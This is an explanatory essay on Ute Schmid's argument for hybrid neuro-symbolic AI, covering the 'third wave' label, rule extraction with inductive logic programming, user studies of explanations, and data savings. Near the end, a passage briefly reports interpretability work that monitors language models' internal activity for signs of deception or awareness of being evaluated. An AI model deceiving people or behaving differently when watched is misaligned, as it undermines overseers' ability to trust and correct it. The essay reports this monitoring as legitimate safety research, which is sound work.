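# Ute Schmid's case for hybrid neuro-symbolic "third wave" AI

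## What does Ute Schmid mean by a third wave of AI?

Ute Schmid is a German computer scientist and psychologist who holds the chair of cognitive systems at the University of Bamberg. She argues that AI systems become trustworthy when they combine learning from data with explicit human knowledge, show what their decisions are based on, and let people correct them. For some years she called this the third wave of AI, with expert systems as the first and deep learning as the second. According to KI-Campus' *Prof. Dr Ute Schmid*, she led a project group on comprehensible AI at Fraunhofer IIS, an institute for applied research, from 2020 to 2025. She is also on the board of directors of bidt, the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation.

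Schmid's proposal starts from two ways of building AI. Symbolic AI programs store knowledge in an explicit, readable form, such as rules or logic, and draw inferences from it. In neural learning, a program adjusts the numerical weights of a network until its outputs fit a set of examples. Deep learning does this with networks that have many layers.

A symbolic program for telling towers from bungalows might contain the rule that a building with several windows stacked one above the other is a tower. Anyone can read that rule and object that it also fits an apartment block. But someone first has to tell the program where the windows are, and nobody can write down rules for spotting a window in a grid of pixels. A neural network needs no such rules. Developers train it on labelled photographs until it sorts most new ones correctly, but nobody can tell from its weights why it labels a building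 a tower. In a hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system, a neural network finds the windows and a symbolic part applies rules about how they are arranged. The example comes from Schmid (2025), in *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence"), where a second learning program learns the rules about windows, so no person has to write them.

### The three waves as she tells them

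Schmid gives her fullest account of the history in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Schmid, 2024), a textbook chapter that builds on a German text from 2022. In the 1980s, researchers hoped that expert systems, programs that reason over knowledge collected from specialists, would support work from medical diagnosis to production planning. These hopes were only partly fulfilled. Engineers first had to get the knowledge from the specialists, who could not put much of it into words. The field calls this problem the knowledge engineering bottleneck. People know more than they can tell, which Schmid calls Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi. For example, they can recognise a cat without being able to state the rule they use.

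Deep learning offered a way around this problem. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. With earlier machine learning programs, people first had to extract features such as textures or colour distributions, but AlexNet learned directly from the images.

Schmid does not dispute the success, but she sees drawbacks. She argues that the effort of capturing knowledge has shifted to labelling training examples, and the full ImageNet collection has 14 million images. In specialist fields the labels are also unreliable, since two pathologists can look at the same tissue section and put the tumour in different classes. A network trained to distinguish types of car will label a picture of a washing machine as the most similar car. The finished model is a black box even to the people who built it.

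AI research once dealt almost exclusively with explicit knowledge and now deals almost exclusively with tacit knowledge, a reversal Schmid calls "Polanyi's revenge," borrowing the phrase from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. Researchers discard carefully acquired facts about causes, only to have a machine relearn them imperfectly. She sees the same one-sidedness in both periods, including in their tools. Expert systems had their own programming languages and the Lisp machine, just as deep learning has its own program libraries and graphics processors.

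Schmid's third wave begins with explainable AI (XAI), methods that show what a system's decision was based on. She adds interactive machine learning, in which the model adapts to people's corrections, and hybrid methods, which bring existing knowledge into the learning. She is not proposing a return to expert systems, because their bottleneck remains. She labels the three waves "describe", "categorize" and "explain".

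### Whose third wave?

The scheme and two of the three labels come from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Prabhakar's slides *Powerful But Limited*, from her time as the agency's director, named the waves handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning and contextual adaptation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, David Gunning, who ran the agency's programme on explainable AI, paired them with the verbs "describe", "predict" and "explain". Later, in *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Highnam (2018) changed the middle verb to "recognize", dated the first wave from the 1960s to the 1980s and the second from the 1990s to the present, and labelled the third "emerging".

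Schmid uses the word "explain" differently from DARPA, though. On the slides of Prabhakar and Gunning, third-wave systems explain the world by building "explanatory models for classes of real world phenomena". One of Gunning's examples, a programme called Big Mechanism, was meant to assemble causal models of cell biology from published papers. Systems that explain their own decisions to a user were one of five items on Prabhakar's list of third-wave technologies, which also included continuous learning and "human-machine symbiosis". When DARPA (2018) announced more than $2 billion for a campaign called AI Next, it described third-wave machines as adapting to changing situations and mentioned explainability in passing, alongside common sense. Schmid keeps some of this emphasis on adaptation when she writes of approaches that adapt to users "depending on the context". But she makes explaining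 decisions, the subject of one DARPA research programme, the core of the third wave.

Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb use the slogan in yet another way. *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* (2020) centres on integrating neural networks with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning. Among other things, this integration lets researchers extract symbolic rules from a trained network that help to explain it.

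The two definitions classify some systems differently. A heatmap that marks the pixels behind an ordinary image classifier's decision falls under Schmid's third wave, though it isn't neuro-symbolic. A Logic Tensor Network, which turns logical statements into constraints on a network's training, meets d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's definition even if no user receives an explanation. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb also write that interactive machine learning, one of Schmid's additions, is insufficient insofar as it replaces sound statistical evaluation with users' subjective judgement. Schmid recommends a later version of their paper to her students as an introduction to hybrid AI, without remarking on the difference.

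### What changed between 2020 and 2026

Schmid's own use of the term has also changed. In 2020 she spoke at a German computer science conference in a session with Volker Tresp and Matthias Bethge, organised by Kristian Kersting and Rainer Stiefelhagen. The session led to a joint text, Schmid, Tresp and colleagues (2021), published in *Künstliche Intelligenz* with the subtitle "Die dritte Welle" ("The third wave"). In her part, Schmid reports that a third wave has been proclaimed, in which explainability and partnership replace (*ablösen*) purely data-driven learning. She gives two reasons: good enough data are often unobtainable or very costly, and in many areas the decisions of black-box models are legally and ethically inadmissible. The second is a sweeping claim, and she cites no law for it. Her part does not mention hybrid AI. Tresp's part, on machine learning with knowledge graphs (networks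 of linked facts), comes closer to the idea, but the five authors name hybrid approaches only in their joint conclusion.

Schmid's May 2021 conference talk, *The Third Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, had the same emphasis on explanation and interaction (Schmid, 2021).

By the 2024 textbook chapter, "hybrid" had become the first word in her description of third-wave methods. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Schmid, 2024), the slides of a lecture at TU Wien in Vienna, the third wave starts with explainable AI, which she dates from 2016, "soon extended to" hybrid AI, interactive machine learning and trustworthy AI.

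The 2025 German chapter (in a book with a 2026 copyright date) no longer uses the phrase "third wave". Schmid now starts from the requirements that an expert group drew up for the European Commission in 2019 and asks which methods serve each of them. She discusses hybrid AI under performance and robustness, as "ein möglicher Zugang" (one possible approach). She also describes the new methods as extending (*erweitern*) the core methods of machine learning, whereas in 2020 she described the third wave as replacing purely data-driven learning.

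Schmid's abstract in *Trustworthy AI* for a lecture in Erlangen on 16 November 2026 (Schmid, 2026) also doesn't use the phrase "third wave". She still includes all three ingredients, as challenges for collaboration between people and AI. She adds a newer worry, which she calls the efficiency competency dilemma: people who delegate too much to AI lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

Schmid gives no reason for dropping the label, but the rise of generative AI may have made it awkward. In the Vienna slides she describes generative AI, the family that includes large language models (networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate text), as "the next very powerful approach" after deep learning. On that account, deep learning was followed by more learning from data, on a far larger scale, and her own methods had to catch up with it. In the 2025 chapter she writes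 that research on trustworthiness methods for generative AI is still at the beginning.

Her public statements develop in a similar way. In bidt's *It's always impressive to realise what humans can do*, an interview from about the time she joined the institute's board in February 2020, she says that purely autonomous machine learning is not even possible in many areas, especially where people must be able to trace a decision, as in medicine. In bidt's *The AI Scout*, a profile from around early 2021, she asks for AI that is "interactive and explainable" and rejects full automation in any field, because people who only approve decisions lose control and competence. She does not mention hybrid AI in either piece.

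Schmid does not seem to reserve the symbolic half of her programme for colleagues. Her academic accounts of the third wave in those years also dwelt on explanation and interaction, and she later promoted hybrid AI in public. In November 2023 she was one of two named experts behind Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Hybride KI*, a short paper from a German expert network. Her comment in it is almost entirely about hybrid AI, which she says saves data and gives more robust models because what is already known need not be learned again. acatech's *Hybrid AI*, a news item from the German academy of engineering, published the remark in English.

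In other appearances, Schmid discusses trust and public understanding of AI. In Fraunhofer IIS's *AI Series* (2020), she and her colleague Dominik Seuss explain why people need transparency in AI systems. bidt's *Ute Schmid at vhs.wissen live* reports that she told an adult-education audience that people have to calibrate their trust in AI and that their own expertise is central to using it well. In *We need to get started with AI*, an interview for the consultancy zeb, she recommends that everybody have a basic understanding of AI methods.

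### The argument, and how much it claims

Schmid does not number her premises. Set out in order, the argument of the 2024 chapter runs roughly like this:

1. Much human knowledge is tacit. Where nobody can describe a problem explicitly, nobody can program the solution, and a machine has to learn it from examples.
2. A learned model generalises from a sample, so it will sometimes be wrong. The risk grows where data are scarce, badly labelled or unlike the cases that come up later.
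3. In some uses such errors are intolerable. One wrong picture in a hundred does not matter in an image search, but one wrong diagnosis in a hundred does.
4. To recognise and correct errors, it helps people to see which information a decision rested on. Deep networks do not show this unaided, so they need methods of explanation.
5. Some knowledge is already explicit. A model that takes it into account needs less data and copes better with unfamiliar inputs.
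6. Experts who cannot put their knowledge into words can often still recognise a wrong answer, or a wrong reason for it. A system that accepts such corrections takes in that knowledge too.

Schmid derives a division of labour from this and ties it to the Commission's guidelines. Explanation serves transparency and human oversight, hybrid methods serve robustness and safety, and interaction serves oversight and human autonomy. The 2025 chapter makes nearly the same assignments, but adds ordinary performance testing alongside hybrid AI for robustness, and methods against bias for fairness. For the remaining three of the seven requirements (privacy and data governance, social and environmental well-being, and accountability), she names no AI method and looks instead to law, general computer science and the social setting.

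The fourth premise has become stronger. In 2024 Schmid wrote that understanding the basis of a decision "can be very helpful", but in 2025 she writes that people can judge the reliability of an output *only* if they can follow what it was based on. The later claim is too strong as it stands. In the same chapter she describes the standard way of estimating a classifier's reliability, which is to run it on labelled examples held back from training, and this requires no explanation. She does have a good reply. If many horse photographs in a collection carry the same source tag, a network can learn to detect the tag, and it will still pass the test because the held-back photographs carry the tag too. A method that highlights the pixels behind the decision would reveal the problem. Explanation therefore catches a kind of error that testing can miss, which is a good reason to want both.

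Schmid does not claim to have shown that trust requires symbols. She calls explanation, hybrid methods and interaction "relevant ingredients" of trustworthy AI and says that they "can contribute" to the requirements. The roles she gives them leave room for a system with no symbolic part, since heatmaps and example images can explain a decision without rules, and a person can correct a wrong label without them. The case for symbols rests mainly on the fifth premise, about data and robustness. That premise is an empirical claim, and a purely neural system that became robust by other means would meet the requirement just as well. A second, narrower reason for using symbols is that some decisions depend on relations, such as where a tumour lies relative to other tissue, which a sentence expresses much better than a highlighted image.

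She also does not think the ingredients are enough. An explanation may be unfaithful, meaning it does not match how the model reached its output. It may also overload the reader or lull them into accepting the decision without reflection.

The strength of Schmid's claim for hybrid AI depends on what counts as hybrid. Plattform Lernende Systeme distinguishes a narrow sense, which combines symbolic AI with data-driven learning, from a wide sense, which covers any mix of formalised knowledge and machine learning, including physical equations. Its examples include AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016, because it searched a tree of possible moves and used neural networks within that search to recognise patterns. Schmid herself counts retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives looked-up documents or facts before it answers, as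 a combination of knowledge-based methods with neural networks. She is clearly right that hybrid systems work in the wide sense, but few people would disagree. Her position is distinctive if hybrid means having explicit rules and logical inference inside the system, and that narrower claim needs separate evidence.

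## How can symbolic rules make a neural network's decisions understandable and correctable?

Suppose a neural network assigns a scan of bowel tissue to tumour class pT3. These classes record how far a tumour has grown through the bowel wall, and pT4 is the most advanced. A heatmap can confirm that the decision depended on the tumour and not on a mark at the edge of the slide. But it would highlight much the same tissue if the network had assigned the scan to pT4. In her 2024 chapter, Schmid argues that a pathologist who wants to know why the scan was classified as pT3 and not pT4 needs different facts, such as the tumour's diameter and its position relative to other tissue.

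*Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) gives more examples of what highlighting leaves out and formal logic can express. If a network recognises pain in a face, highlighting the eyes does not show that the tightened lids mattered, because a startled face could produce the same highlighting. If it accepts a wheel rim despite air bubbles in the metal, highlighting the bubbles does not show that all of them were smaller than half a millimetre. Highlighting also cannot show that a system judged a person harmless because a weapon was absent.

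### Learning rules from examples

Schmid's group gets such statements from inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples and background knowledge. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, give the standard definition, which has four ingredients:

- background knowledge *B*, the facts and rules the program has at the start
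- positive examples *E⁺*, which belong to the class
- negative examples *E⁻*, which do not
- a hypothesis *H*, the set of rules the program has to find

*B* and *H* together must logically entail all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones:

*B* ∪ *H* ⊨ *e* for every *e* in *E⁺*, and *B* ∪ *H* ⊭ *e* for every *e* in *E⁻*.

In an invented, much simplified example, four scans each show a tumour, some fat and the membrane on the outside of the bowel. In scans 1 and 2 the tumour has reached the membrane, and a pathologist has labelled them pT4. In scans 3 and 4 a strip of fat still separates the tumour from the membrane, and the pathologist has labelled them pT3. The background knowledge lists what each scan contains and which tissues reach which. The program has to learn when a scan is pT4, so scans 1 and 2 are the positive examples and scans 3 and 4 the negative ones.

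The rule "a scan is pT4 if it contains a tumour" fails, because it covers all four scans. Adding "and a membrane" changes nothing. This rule works:

```
pT4(Scan) :- contains(Scan, T), isa(T, tumour),
             contains(Scan, M), isa(M, membrane),
             reaches(T, M).
```

In words, a scan is pT4 if it contains a tumour and a membrane and the tumour reaches the membrane.

Aleph, the ILP program that Rabold and colleagues use, works in the opposite direction. It picks one positive example, say scan 1, and builds the most specific rule that fits it, including incidental details such as the fat lying to the left of the tumour. Then it drops conditions to make the rule more general. It sets aside the examples that the new rule covers and starts again with any that remain. In practice Aleph searches for rules that cover as many positive examples as possible while avoiding the negative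 ones, and the solution need not be perfect.

The finished rule answers the pathologist's question. But ILP needs facts like "the tumour reaches the membrane" as input, and a scan contains only pixels.

### Extracting rules from a network

Rabold and colleagues took the missing facts from inside the network itself. They built a collection of face images, the Picasso dataset, in which the eyes, nose and mouth were either in their proper places or mixed up. They trained three image classifiers that were standard at the time (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50) to tell the proper faces from the scrambled ones, using about 18,000 images. All three were right on more than 99% of the test images. The researchers then extracted rules in three steps:

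1. **Find the concepts.** For eyes, nose and mouth, they trained small linear classifiers on the numbers that an intermediate layer of the network computes on the way to its answer. Each classifier predicts, position by position, whether, say, a nose is there. This took 500 images per concept with the feature already marked. The predicted areas matched the real ones only loosely, with overlap scores that started just above 0.22 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.
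2. **State the relations.** They took the midpoint of each predicted area as the position of that feature and compared coordinates. One part counts as above another if it is higher up and the sideways distance is no more than twice the vertical distance. The results are facts such as `top_of(nose1, mouth1)`.
3. **Learn the rules.** They gave Aleph 100 images, 50 that the network had accepted as faces and 50 that it had rejected, choosing the ones closest to the borderline. The labels were the network's own verdicts, right or wrong, because the rules were meant to imitate the network.

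For VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, Aleph learned that an image is a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and some third part above the nose. The rule for AlexNet also required the third part to be left of the nose. The rules gave the same answer as the networks on 99.05% to 99.75% of 1,998 test images. Such a set of rules is a surrogate model, a simpler, readable model that imitates an opaque one.

The high agreement is weak evidence that the rules match how the networks work. The networks were right more than 99% of the time, so any rule that sorts these images correctly will agree with them about as often, even one written by somebody who never saw the networks. A correct rule is also easy to find for this dataset. The features only swap places, so if the nose and mouth are where they belong, the eyes must be too. An image with one eye on the chin would also satisfy the rule, but this test does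 not show how the networks would classify it.

A better test is to remove a concept and see whether the network's answer changes. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from Schmid's group, describes CoReX, a method that masks concepts to find which ones the decision depends on. CoReX also learns rules about the relations between concepts.

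A second weakness is that people choose the vocabulary in advance. For example, if researchers had searched only for heads, legs and tails in the network that recognised horses by a source tag in the photograph, Aleph might well have returned a sensible rule about heads and legs. The rule would have agreed with the network on most images, because the tagged photographs do show horses. It could not have included the tag, because nobody had looked for it, but a heatmap would have revealed it. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts may not be the ones the network uses, and suggest starting from a much larger set.

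Heatmaps have the opposite weakness. They mark the same object whether a network relies on its shape, as it should, or on its colour. Stammer (2021) tested this in *Right for the Right Concept* using CLEVR-Hans, a set of artificial scenes with misleading regularities built in. Symbolic explanations exposed some of these regularities that visual explanations could not, and feedback on the symbolic explanations could be used to correct the model. The two kinds of explanation reveal different errors, so it makes sense to use both.

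Rabold and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. The method assumed exactly one nose, one mouth and two eyes, all of roughly constant size. They did not test whether people understood the rules.

### Why not use readable models from the start?

Schmid accepts that an explanation may be unfaithful to the model. In 2025 she gave the example of LIME, a popular method that deletes groups of pixels to see which ones a classification depends on. Schallner and colleagues had found in 2020 that the pixels LIME marks as relevant vary strongly with how it groups them. Schmid adds that researchers who propose a new explanation method now have to evaluate its faithfulness.

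Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). For important decisions, she wants models that people can read in the first place. She argues that an explanation will mislead people in some cases unless it matches the black box perfectly, and then it could replace the black box.

Schmid's 2025 chapter treats such models as a limited alternative because decision trees and ILP programs only work on data already in symbolic form, such as blood pressure readings or the structure of a molecule. For images, she points to the hybrid design in the tower and bungalow example.

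The hybrid design seems stronger than a surrogate, whose rules describe a decision the network has already made. In the hybrid, the rules make the decision themselves, so they can't misrepresent that step. Schmid and Rudin are close on this point. The network can still misread the image, and if it mistakes fat for tumour, the rules will produce a clear explanation of a wrong diagnosis. The rules also can't use anything in the image that nobody has named, which could reduce accuracy where experts rely on impressions they can't put into words.

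### Near misses and corrections

Schmid also explains decisions with examples, including near misses. A near miss closely resembles the members of a class, but the model puts it in a different class. Her illustration is a small wild cat that looks much like a house cat. In the slides of her Vienna lecture, she traces the idea to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on teaching a computer from examples.

Near misses work because people usually want to know why something is one thing rather than another. On the slides, Schmid uses an example from the computer scientist Tim Miller. To explain why the animal in a picture is a beetle and not a spider, it is enough to mention its six legs, without describing its eyes or wings. In the tissue example, scan 3 is a near miss for scan 1. It shows the same tissues, but the tumour has not reached the membrane, and that one difference decides the class. Near misses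 can also help when experts cannot easily name the relevant property, such as a particular shape. The images then serve as the explanation, without any rules.

Experts who can see the reasons for a decision can object to them. *Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine* (Schmid and Finzel, 2020) describes a system designed to let them do so. It proposes a diagnosis, which the pathologist can accept, correct or ask to have explained. Its distinctive feature is that the pathologist can also correct the explanation, and that correction constrains what Aleph may learn next.

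Suppose scans 1 and 2 came from a laboratory that stains tissue blue, and Aleph learned the rule that blue scans are pT4. Both diagnoses are right, so a pathologist who could only correct labels would have nothing to change. If the pathologist can see the rule, they can exclude stain colour from it. Aleph then has to find another rule that fits, and the obvious candidate is that the tumour reaches the membrane.

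If the rules make the decision, correcting them corrects the system. If they are only a surrogate that describes the network, the pathologist's correction doesn't change the network until someone retrains it. In 2019, Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting proposed a way to do this retraining. The user marks the irrelevant part of an example, and the program adds copies of the example to the training data, with that part varied and the label unchanged. Schmid's group has applied the technique to medical images, and has worked with Porsche Digital on interactive inspection of welding seams.

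In the bidt interview *I would never walk across a bridge that an AI system built*, Schmid presents correction as a matter of control. She says that a medical expert should always have a veto over the system's diagnosis, and that being able to correct it is important for preventing blind trust. Her academic writing is more cautious. The 2024 chapter says one "can assume" that correction reduces blind trust, and the Vienna slides say it "might" be a cure.

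Schmid would not cross a bridge that AI alone had calculated and built, because there must still be experts who can check the calculations. This bridge, which gives the title its image, is a good argument for keeping expertise but a weaker one for explanations, because engineers can check whether a bridge will bear its load without knowing how the designer arrived at the plan. A diagnosis is much harder to check independently, so the reasons behind it matter more.

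Schmid also asks, but does not answer, who may correct a model when the correction changes how it behaves for everyone. Pathologists sometimes disagree about the class of a tumour, so one expert may consider another's correction wrong.

### Do explanations help people?

People also have to be able to use the rules they are given. Ai and colleagues, including Schmid, tested this with noughts and crosses disguised as the Island Game, in which players claim territories and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The explanations came from a purely symbolic program that had learned to win at noughts and crosses, so faithfulness was not an issue.

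The program learned separate rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule is to create two pairs while leaving the opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The three-move rule builds on the two-move rule and also requires the player to think through the opponent's reply.

Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions and then answered 15 more. During training everyone learned which moves were correct, but only one group received explanations, in words and pictures. The researchers recruited 90 people through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the 58 whose first scores were close to the average, 29 in each group. The results depended on the difficulty:

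| Position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No significant benefit |
| Win in two moves | Better performance than the group without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Worse performance after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and applying it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule saves no effort. The three-move rule expands to seven clauses, while the participants' written answers suggested they could manage about two.

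The evidence is thin. The researchers estimated the two-clause limit from the same experiment it is meant to explain. A second sample of students in Bamberg showed no significant effect, but the main analysis included only nine of them, two who received no explanations and seven who did. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses also showed no consistent effect.

Even so, the result for three moves is awkward for Schmid's programme. The rule was correct and symbolic, and the researchers had translated it into plain English, yet it seems to have made people worse at the task. Rules for diagnosing a tumour could easily run to more than seven clauses. In the paper Schmid contributed to, Plattform Lernende Systeme likewise says rules can serve as explanations only if they are not too complex and readers have the relevant knowledge.

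A larger experiment had more favourable results. In *Explaining Machine Learned Relational Concepts in Visual Domains*, Thaler and Schmid (2021) asked 190 people to classify aerial views of fictitious ancient grave sites with the help of an AI system. The researchers varied whether participants received verbal explanations and whether they received information about the system's errors. Participants who received explanations understood better what the classification depended on, were more confident, and trusted the system more. Together with the system, they also performed better on new cases.

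The gain in joint performance is the best support here for Schmid's view that verbal explanations help people work with AI. The gain in trust is harder to judge, because more trust is an improvement only if people still doubt the system when it is wrong, and an overall increase does not show that they do.

In her 2025 chapter, Schmid warns that people may blindly follow an AI system because it seems objective or because they are short of time. She suggests letting the system work in the background and intervene only when its answer differs from the one the person has already entered. In 2024 she recommended giving explanations only when someone has a specific need for them, to avoid overloading people.

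### Language models and the non-symbolic alternative

These methods were made for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Large language models (LLMs) write open-ended text, and in 2024 Schmid said that current XAI methods were not suited to explaining it. Users of an LLM may want to know whether a statement is true, where it came from, whether it draws on copyrighted text, and why the model included one thing and left out another. Rules like the one about noses and mouths don't answer such questions. In 2025 she held people alone responsible for checking generated content. Her project pAIrProg (2024–2028) studies how writing program code with AI affects people's performance and trust.

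LLMs also weaken her original objection to heatmaps. An LLM that accepts images can fluently describe a tumour's size and position, so rules are no longer the only way to get a verbal explanation. Faithfulness is the harder problem, because nothing guarantees that the description matches the computation behind the answer. Schmid compares unfaithful explanations to the plausible but false reasons that people sincerely give for their behaviour.

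Mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the computations inside neural networks, approaches this problem without ILP. Like Rabold and colleagues, its researchers look for concepts in a network's intermediate layers, but they do not generally try to turn what they find into logical rules. Rabold and colleagues suggested that the search for concepts could be extended to text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, describes what the field had yet to solve.

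One of them, Jack Lindsey, leads a team at Anthropic that uses these methods to audit the company's production models. According to his profile (*Jack Lindsey*) on the site of MATS, a research training programme, this includes monitoring the models' neural activity for signs of deception or awareness of being evaluated.

Unlike Schmid's rule-based methods, the non-symbolic route has therefore reached language models in everyday use. But Schmid wants the pathologist to have reasons that an expert can check line by line and correct, and a warning sign of deception doesn't provide them. When researchers read a concept off a model's internal activity, they also still have to show that the model uses it, as with the rules for the Picasso faces.

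## Does using existing knowledge reduce the data needed and make AI more robust?

Schmid's case for hybrid AI depends on an idea from a caption in her 2024 chapter: "What we already know we do not need to learn (over and over) again." She expects a program that starts with some knowledge to need fewer examples, so people have less to label and computers use less energy on storage and processing. She also says such a program is less prone to unwanted bias and copes better with inputs unlike those it trained on. She writes that knowledge "could" save data, labelling and energy, but she states the gains in bias and robustness as facts. She does not measure any of these five benefits.

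### How knowledge saves examples

Suppose a factory wants a program to learn which parts to reject, and a camera detects whether each part is cracked, scratched or discoloured. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of part. A rule has to accept or reject each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each labelled part of a new kind halves the number of rules left, first to 128, then to 64, and so on. Without other knowledge, the program needs a labelled example of each of the eight kinds to identify the right rule.

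Now an engineer tells the program that exactly one of the three flaws matters. Only three rules remain, and the program needs at most two examples to choose between them. If the factory rejects a part that is only cracked, cracks matter. If not, a part that is only scratched shows which of the other two flaws does. With ten possible flaws, the program would need 1,024 examples without the engineer's hint and at most four well-chosen ones with it.

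But suppose the engineer is wrong, and the factory rejects only parts that are both cracked and scratched. The program learns that parts with only a crack or only a scratch are fine, and concludes that discolouration must be the problem, although it has never seen a discoloured part. Existing knowledge lets a program draw conclusions about cases its examples don't cover, but the examples may not show when that knowledge is false.

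Recursive rules, which solve a problem by applying themselves to a smaller version of it, can reduce the data needed even further. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of finding the last letter of a word. Without recursion, a program needs a separate rule for every word length, but a recursive program needs only two rules. If nothing follows the first letter, that letter is the answer. Otherwise, the program drops the first letter and tries again. Some systems can learn such programs from a single example.

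### The Tower of Hanoi rule

Schmid's example is the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, moving one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten, but the rule stays the same length however many discs there are.

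Schmid, Hofmann and Kitzelmann (2009), in *Analytical Inductive Programming as a Cognitive Rule Acquisition Devise*, gave their program Igor2 the solutions for one, two and three discs. In 0.076 seconds it produced a program that, in simplified notation, works like this:

```
solve(1, start, spare, target):
    move disc 1 to target

solve(n, start, spare, target):
    solve(n - 1, start, target, spare)
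    move disc n to target
    solve(n - 1, spare, start, target)
```

Disc 1 is the smallest. The second part is the three-step rule above. Its first line moves the smaller discs to the spare peg, so the spare and target pegs swap roles for that step.

Igor2 builds a program from regularities it finds in the examples, rather than generating candidate programs and testing them. In the three-disc Tower of Hanoi solution, for instance, the first three moves are the two-disc solution with the pegs renamed, and so are the last three. Schmid used this puzzle and number series to illustrate this kind of learning in a July 2025 talk at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Given 3, 5, 7, 9, such a learner would abstract the pattern "add two" instead of trying formulas until one fits.

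Igor2 had a lot of help, though. Its examples were complete, error-free solutions, and they had to be the smallest cases. Schmid and colleagues rewrote plans by hand into the program's notation, which already ordered the discs by size, supplied the move operation and gave each peg its role. Igor2 cannot handle uncertainty, so a single wrong move in an example could make it fail.

Magiera, Wiebel-Herboth and Jäkel (2026), in *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic*, object that Igor2 and similar systems rely on restrictions that depend on the target concept and fix in advance which programs they can find. Their own system starts with an empty knowledge base and a few general templates for rules. It learns number symbols, then counting, then recursive programs for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One set of examples for addition has three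 correct sums and two wrong ones. Each concept the system learns becomes available for learning the next, which is close to Schmid's slogan. But people chose the concepts, their order and the examples, on the model of primary school, and so moved much of the prior knowledge from the notation into the curriculum.

Two older systems help to separate the value of prior structure from the value of symbols. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a program that searched for the Tower of Hanoi solution about 1,000 times faster because it had already learned a simpler recursion. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) shows that neural networks can also benefit from built-in structure. Its neural system trained on two discs and then solved larger puzzles because its designers had set up the task recursively.

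### Hybrid designs and rules as safety limits

The 2023 Plattform Lernende Systeme paper, with expertise from Schmid and the roboticist Elsa Kirchner, describes two basic ways to combine knowledge and learning.

In a nested system, one component sits inside the other, like the neural networks within AlphaGo's search. In the reverse arrangement, a neural network can work on a graph of known facts, such as who supplies whom, and predict missing links to help a company manage supply chain risks. In a cooperative system, the components stay separate and each one's output becomes the other's input. A partly cooperative system passes results in only one direction, as when a symbolic surrogate model explains a trained network.

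The paper also proposes using rules to limit what a robot may do. One example is an exoskeleton for stroke patients with a paralysed arm. A learned model predicts which movement the patient intends from brain and muscle signals. The system then uses rules to check the prediction against other evidence, such as where the patient is looking, and further rules to keep the interaction safe. Kirchner recommends embedding hybrid AI in rule-based basic functions in this way.

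In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) similarly combine a learned robot controller with a task graph that records which steps depend on which and which transitions are valid. They study its use in clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments.

Safety limits are probably the most convincing use of explicit knowledge, because they don't require the learned part of the system to be right. A rule that an exoskeleton must never bend an elbow past a certain angle applies even in situations the training data didn't cover. Such a rule makes the system more robust by reducing the harm from errors, but it doesn't improve the prediction of what the patient wants. It also fails if the sensor misreads the angle.

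### What controlled comparisons show

The 2023 paper promises savings in data and energy but reports no measurements of them. The best direct test comes from outside Schmid's group. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm use blocks to solve the puzzle Schmid uses, the Tower of Hanoi. They compared a hybrid system with π0, a vision-language-action model (a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements). The training times come from Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*.

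| | Hybrid system | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50 demonstrations of stacking | 300 episodes, half of them full solutions |
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% (better of two versions) |
| Success with four blocks, new to both | 78% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | More than a day and a half |

Training the hybrid used about 1% of the energy, even though the comparison counts only the fine-tuning of π0 and not its original training.

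These large differences don't come entirely from knowledge of the puzzle. Duggan and colleagues also tested a version of π0 that received a correct plan one instruction at a time, and it also failed every four-block attempt. So the neural model had trouble carrying out the moves as well as choosing them. The hybrid had a separate detector for locating the blocks, and each of its controllers received only the positions of the objects relevant to the current step. The symbolic rules determined which objects those were, so they account for some of the hybrid's advantage, but the experiment cannot show how much.

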